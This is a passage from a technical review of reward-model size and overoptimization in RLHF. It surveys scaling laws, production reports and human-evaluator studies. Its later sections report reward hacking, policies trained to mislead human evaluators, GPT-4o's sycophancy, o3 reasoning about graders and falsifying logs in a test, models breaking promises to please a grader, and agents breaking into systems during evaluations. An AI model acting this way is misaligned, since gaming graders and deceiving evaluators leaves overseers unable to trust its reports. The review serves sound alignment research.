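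With the 72B reward model, NVIDIA's 8B policy did about equally well with and without these restraints, scoring 89.1 and 89.4 after the style correction. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the 8B policy started out much stronger, scoring 70.0 on Arena Hard, without the correction, before any RLHF. A fair test of whether a larger reward model can replace the restraints would need the same policy in both sets of runs.

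Hou and colleagues compared 9B and 32B reward models under PPO. The 32B model led to consistently better results in mathematics, science and programming, but the 9B model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, which tests how well a model meets users' requests. They suggest that the larger model may have overfitted noise in the preference data. The AlignBench result conflicts with NVIDIA's finding on Arena Hard, possibly because of the data, since NVIDIA trained its reward models for a single pass and found that longer training made them worse.

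Other reports measure only accuracy. Meta found that larger reward models did better with the same amount of data and that accuracy had not levelled off. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA trained a 70B Llama 3 model and the 340B Nemotron-4 model on the same 10,000 preference pairs. The 70B model scored 88.8% on RewardBench and the 340B model scored 92.0%. The models came from different families, so they differ in more than size.

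The 340B model's score of 92.0% was the highest on that benchmark in June 2024. Eighteen months later, NVIDIA's 7B reward model matched it with newer pre-training and about eight times as many preference pairs. Yet it was the 7B model whose preference for length the policy exploited, and a developer relying on the benchmark would not have known this in advance.

### Overoptimization at the chosen sizes

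The table lists developers' choices but is not evidence that those choices prevented overoptimization, because a developer that releases one model has no matching run with a different reward model for comparison. Developers also stop training early, add KL penalties, collect new data and discard bad checkpoints, and any of these could explain a good result.

InstructGPT's largest policy had 175B parameters, and its reward model had one-thirtieth as many. Human raters still preferred the policy's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, so a low ratio alone doesn't mean that a reward model is too small to provide a useful signal. But training stopped after 256,000 answers and used a KL penalty throughout, so the result doesn't show how much further the policy could have been trained before its answers got worse.

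Overoptimization can also differ between tasks within one run, where the size ratio is the same for both. Bai and colleagues, who used other size ratios in their robustness experiments, trained a 52B policy against a 52B reward model and tracked its scores on held-out prompts. The policy's scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers reached the extreme upper end of those in the reward model's data, while its scores on ordinary requests for help stayed well within the usual range. They concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably still under-optimized for helpfulness.

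Nemotron-Cascade used a 72B reward model to train 8B and 14B policies, but the larger reward model did not prevent side effects. RLHF raised the policies' Arena Hard scores by 18 to 20 points, but their scores fell on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys exact instructions such as a word limit. The drop was 21 points for the two 8B policies and 12 for the 14B one. NVIDIA attributes it partly to the reward model, which favored qualities people like even when they conflicted with the instructions. The reward model may have predicted preferences well and still been the wrong measure of how well the policies followed exact instructions.

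NVIDIA took further precautions despite the reward model's size. It used only RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts outside that data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It also removed mathematics problems, because including them lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2% in early experiments.

Meta tested for overoptimization by scoring successive versions of Llama 2 with another reward model, trained on a wide range of public data, to see whether the results diverged from those of its main reward models. They did not. The researchers suggested that regular updates with new preference data may have helped, an explanation that does not involve model size. For the first Gemma models, Google used a strong language model as a separate rater to compare the policy with baseline models, partly to reduce reward hacking (*Gemma*, 2024).

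A reward model much larger than the policy does not guarantee a good policy. In Frick and colleagues' comparison, Nemotron-4's 340B reward model was more than 40 times the size of the policy and came last.

### From scores to written verdicts

In 2024, NVIDIA switched from a generative judge to a scalar reward model for Nemotron-4's preference data. The judge, used for early versions of the data, was a language model prompted to compare answers in both orders. NVIDIA then found that its 340B reward model was 87% accurate on RewardBench's hard chat questions, compared with 54% for the judge, and used the reward model for later versions.

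NVIDIA moved the other way in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), whose reward model is a version of Qwen3-235B further trained on preference data. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The first Nemotron-Cascade paper had suggested a large generative reward model as a possible remedy for the drop in IFEval scores.

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model with 235B parameters, of which 22B are active for each token. It therefore has more than three times as many parameters as the earlier 72B reward model but uses less than a third as many per token. The total determines how much memory the weights need, while the active parameters determine the computation per token. Neither number is clearly the right one for a size ratio. Knowledge seems to depend partly on the total, so a ratio based only on active parameters could understate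 such a judge's ability.

A judge that writes out its reasoning can take more computation than a larger scalar model. NVIDIA compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, and eight answers make 28 pairs. Suppose each answer has 600 tokens and the judge writes 2,000 tokens per comparison. Judging the group would then take nearly six times as much computation as scoring each answer once with a 72B scalar model, even though the judge uses fewer parameters per token. The computation grows roughly with the square of the group size, since 16 answers make 120 pairs.

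NVIDIA adjusted the larger judge's rewards for length and gave a bonus to concise answers of sufficient quality, mainly to stop answers from becoming too long and costly. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA had considered such adjustments unnecessary for RLHF because the 72B model's scores were already good enough.

### Policies that grade themselves

When a policy grades its own answers, the judge and policy are always the same size, but the risk of overoptimization depends on which copy of the policy does the grading. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, the gap view predicts that exploitation becomes easier during training, because the policy starts out as capable as the judge and then improves while the judge stays the same.

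When the policy being trained is also the judge, training can improve its judgment, but any update that changes how it writes may also change how it scores answers. Suppose training makes the policy write slightly more confidently and score confident answers slightly higher. The next update would then push harder in the same direction, and comparing the policy's scores over time would not reveal the problem because the scoring standard would have changed too. A developer can limit this drift by regularly testing or retraining the judge on answers with known labels.

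DPO's implicit reward model is a limited form of self-grading, but it scores no new answers during training, so it can't enter the same loop. Yue and Vance used another form, rewarding a policy for repeating its most common answer from before training. That target stays fixed, which prevents drift but also reinforces any mistake the policy makes consistently.

These arrangements all have the same size ratio but can fail in different ways. When a policy grades itself, it is more useful to know whether the judge changes and what keeps it tied to outside evidence than to know how many parameters it has.

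### Programmatic checks

For some tasks, developers have replaced the reward model with a program, so there is no reward model size to compare with the policy's. JetBrains' Mellum 2, for example, did not need a reward model because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has an answer that a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that a reward model's "noise could dominate the gradient signal".

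*Nemotron-Cascade* uses both approaches in sequence. After RLHF with the 72B reward model, the policies trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for the correct final answer, and on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing every test. For repairs to real software, NVIDIA avoided running the code and instead rewarded similarity to the repair a person had written. That reward needs no preference data, but it is a proxy, since a different repair could work equally well.

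A programmatic check can be exact and still miss most of what makes an answer good. When NVIDIA trained policies to follow instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words", a bad summary of 250 words received full reward. In early experiments, training on these checks alone made the answers less in line with human preferences. *Tulu 3* also warns that higher rewards from programmatic checks do not guarantee a higher average score on other tests.

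NVIDIA's solution for its dedicated reasoning models was to bring the reward model back in a limited role:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails.

Here z is the answer's score from the 72B reward model, minus the group's average and divided by its standard deviation. A passing answer earns 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. An answer that breaks the instructions earns nothing, whatever its score, so the reward model can affect only the order of the answers that pass.

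With this combined reward, the 8B reasoning policy's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its Arena Hard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3. The policy could no longer raise its reward by ignoring the instructions, but it could still exploit the reward model's errors in answers that passed the check.

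## Whether the curves carry over to frontier-scale training

A developer of a frontier model can't afford to repeat a training run against several sizes of reward model to find out where answer quality peaks. It would be far cheaper to measure the curve on small models and extrapolate. The case for extrapolating is that the curves are regular. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew a thousandfold, Coste and colleagues saw the same trend in another model family, and NVIDIA found that larger reward models were still better at 72B.

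The case against is that frontier training differs from those experiments in more than size.

| Condition | Experiments behind the 2022 laws | Production training, as far as developers have described it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3M to 3B | Up to 340B |
| Policy | 1.2B and 6B | Up to 340B |
| Standard of quality | A 6B gold model, correct by definition | People, who can be wrong |
| Answers | Replies to written instructions | Often thousands of tokens of reasoning before the reply |
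| Reward | One score | Often several signals with different weights |
| Reward model during training | Frozen | Sometimes retrained between rounds |
| Policy's knowledge of the grader | Too little to manipulate it, in the researchers' view | Some models reason about how a grader will score them |

### Two orders of magnitude

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 reward model has about 113 times as many parameters as the largest proxy in the 2022 study, or 2.1 orders of magnitude more. The largest policies differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of their current flagship models, so the actual gap may be larger. A reward model with a trillion parameters would be 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than the study's largest proxy.

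Predictions for frontier-scale reward models can depend heavily on how the trend in β is fitted. Suppose, as an invented example, that α in the PPO law is 1 and that β falls from 0.8 for a 3M reward model to 0.35 for a 3B one. The gold reward then peaks at 41 nats for the 3B model. A researcher could assume that β falls by 0.15 with every tenfold increase in size, or that it falls by 24%. Between 3M and 3B, the two fits give values of β within 0.05 of each other, so noisy data might not distinguish them. At 30B, the first fit puts the peak at about 3,000 nats and the second at about 250. At 300B, the first puts it at about 3 × 10^16 nats and the second at about 2,700.

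The extrapolation assumes that β keeps falling along the same line, which it may not. If the trend flattens, the peak will come sooner than predicted. The direction of the trend is more likely to carry over than its exact values, since larger reward models also helped in experiments well beyond 3B parameters. The evidence on policy size is thinner. Hou and colleagues trained policies of up to 200B parameters, but they compared sizes only by the gain at the end of training and didn't give a curve.

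### Errors that raters share

In production the preference labels come from people, whose choices can differ from what they want. A synthetic gold model leaves out this mismatch. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

If R is the proxy reward, H is the raters' judgment and Q is true quality, then

R − Q = (R − H) + (H − Q).

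The synthetic curves measure only the reward model's error in predicting the raters. A larger reward model can reduce that error, but it can't reduce the raters' own errors, because it learns to predict those too.

To see what this does to the peak, suppose that the raters' approval follows the PPO law and that their shared error grows in proportion to the distance d, so that H − Q = s·d. Then

Q = d(α − s − β log d), with its peak at d* = exp((α − s)/β − 1).

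With α = 1, β = 0.25 and s = 0.25, true quality peaks at about 55 nats and is back where it started by about 400 nats, where approval peaks. Between those two points, any test that relies on the same raters would show steady improvement.

Shared errors therefore make true quality peak earlier, and the shift is proportionally larger for better reward models. With β = 0.5 and the same s, the peak moves only from 7.4 nats to 2.7. Halving β would delay the peak in approval 55-fold but the peak in true quality only 20-fold. A larger reward model still helps in this example, but less than a synthetic curve would suggest. The example assumes that the shared error grows linearly, and nobody has measured s.

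### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

There is evidence that the second bracket grows during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after PPO. Its 7B-parameter policies are far weaker than current models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it used human evaluators, which most overoptimization studies don't.

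One policy answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena preferences. A second policy wrote programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

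The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They did not know which version of the policy had produced an output.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
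|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

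The exploits also worked on checks not used in training. In one case, the trained policy wrote a tangled program that passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. Yet the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained policy's program often failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

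When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. But they measured only the beginning and end of training and used one policy size per task, so their results can't show how the raters' error grows with KL or whether it grows faster for larger policies. Evaluators with more time might also have done better.

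*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar split with language models as evaluators. It trained a policy to answer medical questions using the stronger of two graders, then had three frontier models compare the policy's answers with those of the untrained policy. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

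The rubrics were probably part of the problem. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A stronger grader can apply such a rubric more accurately but can't add missing criteria. In medicine and science, the stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half but didn't eliminate it.

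The two graders also made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, though the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely stayed on topic. If larger graders have the same kinds of weaknesses but show them less often, a policy that trains for long enough may still find them.

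### Longer runs and longer answers

A developer leaves the conditions of the 2022 curves by training for much longer, but not simply by omitting the KL penalty, since the main PPO runs had no explicit penalty either. In those runs, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The PPO law predicts that the policy loses its whole gain at e times the peak distance, or after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. At ten times the peak distance, it predicts a score below the starting point by 13 times the peak gain.

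That last figure shows where the law stops being credible, since the law sets no floor under the gold reward. The law is reliable only if training ends within the range over which the researchers fitted the curve, and here it doesn't. A longer run moves further along the curve, which lowers the gold reward if the run has already passed the peak, but the curve's shape beyond the fitted range is unknown. Gao and colleagues also mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings could produce different trends.

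Reasoning models raise a separate problem, because the KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A policy that moves by 0.02 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats over a 500-token reply and 200 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning and reply. If the reward model scores only the reply, much of that movement may not affect the text it scores. True reward could then peak at a far higher KL than for short answers, and a developer who kept the old KL limit would stop training too early.

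### Several rewards at once

The laws assume that one proxy supplies the whole reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) instead describes a reward for ChatGPT that combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The company tunes the relative weights of these signals.

A second reward signal can delay the peak by penalizing an exploit of the first, but it can also make an exploit increase the total reward. Suppose that flattering the user lowers the primary reward by 2 points and raises a user-feedback reward by 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 1 point. With equal weights, it raises the total by half a point. The sign changes when the weight on user feedback passes 0.4, so a small adjustment near that value can determine whether the policy learns to flatter. Researchers could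 not predict this from a smooth curve measured with one reward, whatever the size of the reward models.

OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 resembles this example. The update combined a reward from users' ratings with changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. The company had first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

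The update did well in offline and A/B tests, which is what we would expect if those tests shared the reward's errors. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well to it.

### New reward models and inherited habits

The basic curves also assume a frozen reward model. Retraining it on fresh comparisons between rounds should delay the peak, as the iterated-training formula predicts and as Wolf and colleagues found with small models. But fresh comparisons do not correct an error that the raters share, and they could make it worse. Evaluators in the 2024 experiment judged outputs from the trained policies less accurately than outputs from the untrained ones, so a reward model retrained on such judgments would learn from worse labels in each round.

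The curves also plot KL distance from a starting policy that has not already been optimized against the same kind of reward. In production, a new model may be trained on text that the previous model wrote. It can then have the previous model's bad habits at a KL of zero, and limiting KL from this new starting point will not remove them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

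The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI also found many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again.

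OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge. It also gives no parameter counts in its accounts of the goblin and GPT-4o cases, so neither case is evidence for or against using a larger reward model.

### Policies that reason about the grader

In the 2022 experiments, the policy came across the reward model's errors unintentionally. Gao and colleagues warn that a more capable policy might manipulate the reward model deliberately, in which case "the scaling laws observed in this paper may break down". They add that such manipulation might come with sudden shifts (phase changes) that a smooth trend would not predict.

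A deliberate exploit could need very little KL. If a policy already writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, writing that kind every time takes a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, about as much as best-of-n uses at n = 2,700. A policy that can work out what its grader rewards may try the right kind of answer much sooner than one that varies its answers at random. Gold reward would then fall earlier and more abruptly than the curves predict.

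Growing evidence shows that models reason about their graders, but little of it concerns learned graders. The clearest case with a model as the grader is still Kenton and colleagues' policy, which learned to write comments in its judge's voice. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, during a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before any safety training, o3's written reasoning increasingly mentioned how a task might be scored or monitored. The increase appeared in tests of both capability and alignment, and longer reasoning did not explain it. Newer models have shown the same trend.

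In one quoted example, o3 guessed during an evaluation that a language model might be scoring how believable its answer was. This doesn't show that o3 had exploited such a grader in training. OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare over the same period.

A model's reasoning about a grader does not necessarily affect what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing o3's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. They fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise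 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

The documents described an automatic grader for tasks with checkable answers, not a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore supports the idea that reinforcement learning can make a policy more responsive to its beliefs about a grader, but it does not show how a policy would treat a learned reward model. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during evaluations also involved task scorers, not learned preference models.

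Højmark and colleagues also summarize findings from Anthropic. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its output to match. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, its internal activity showed signs that it was aware of being graded, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. The summary does not specify the kinds of grader involved.

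Developers may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it is still thinking about the grader. In one test that gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, reasoning about scoring or oversight appeared in 54.9% of samples late in the capabilities training and in 2.7% after the remaining training. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or not to write the reasoning down, and that the company is still working on a way to tell which.
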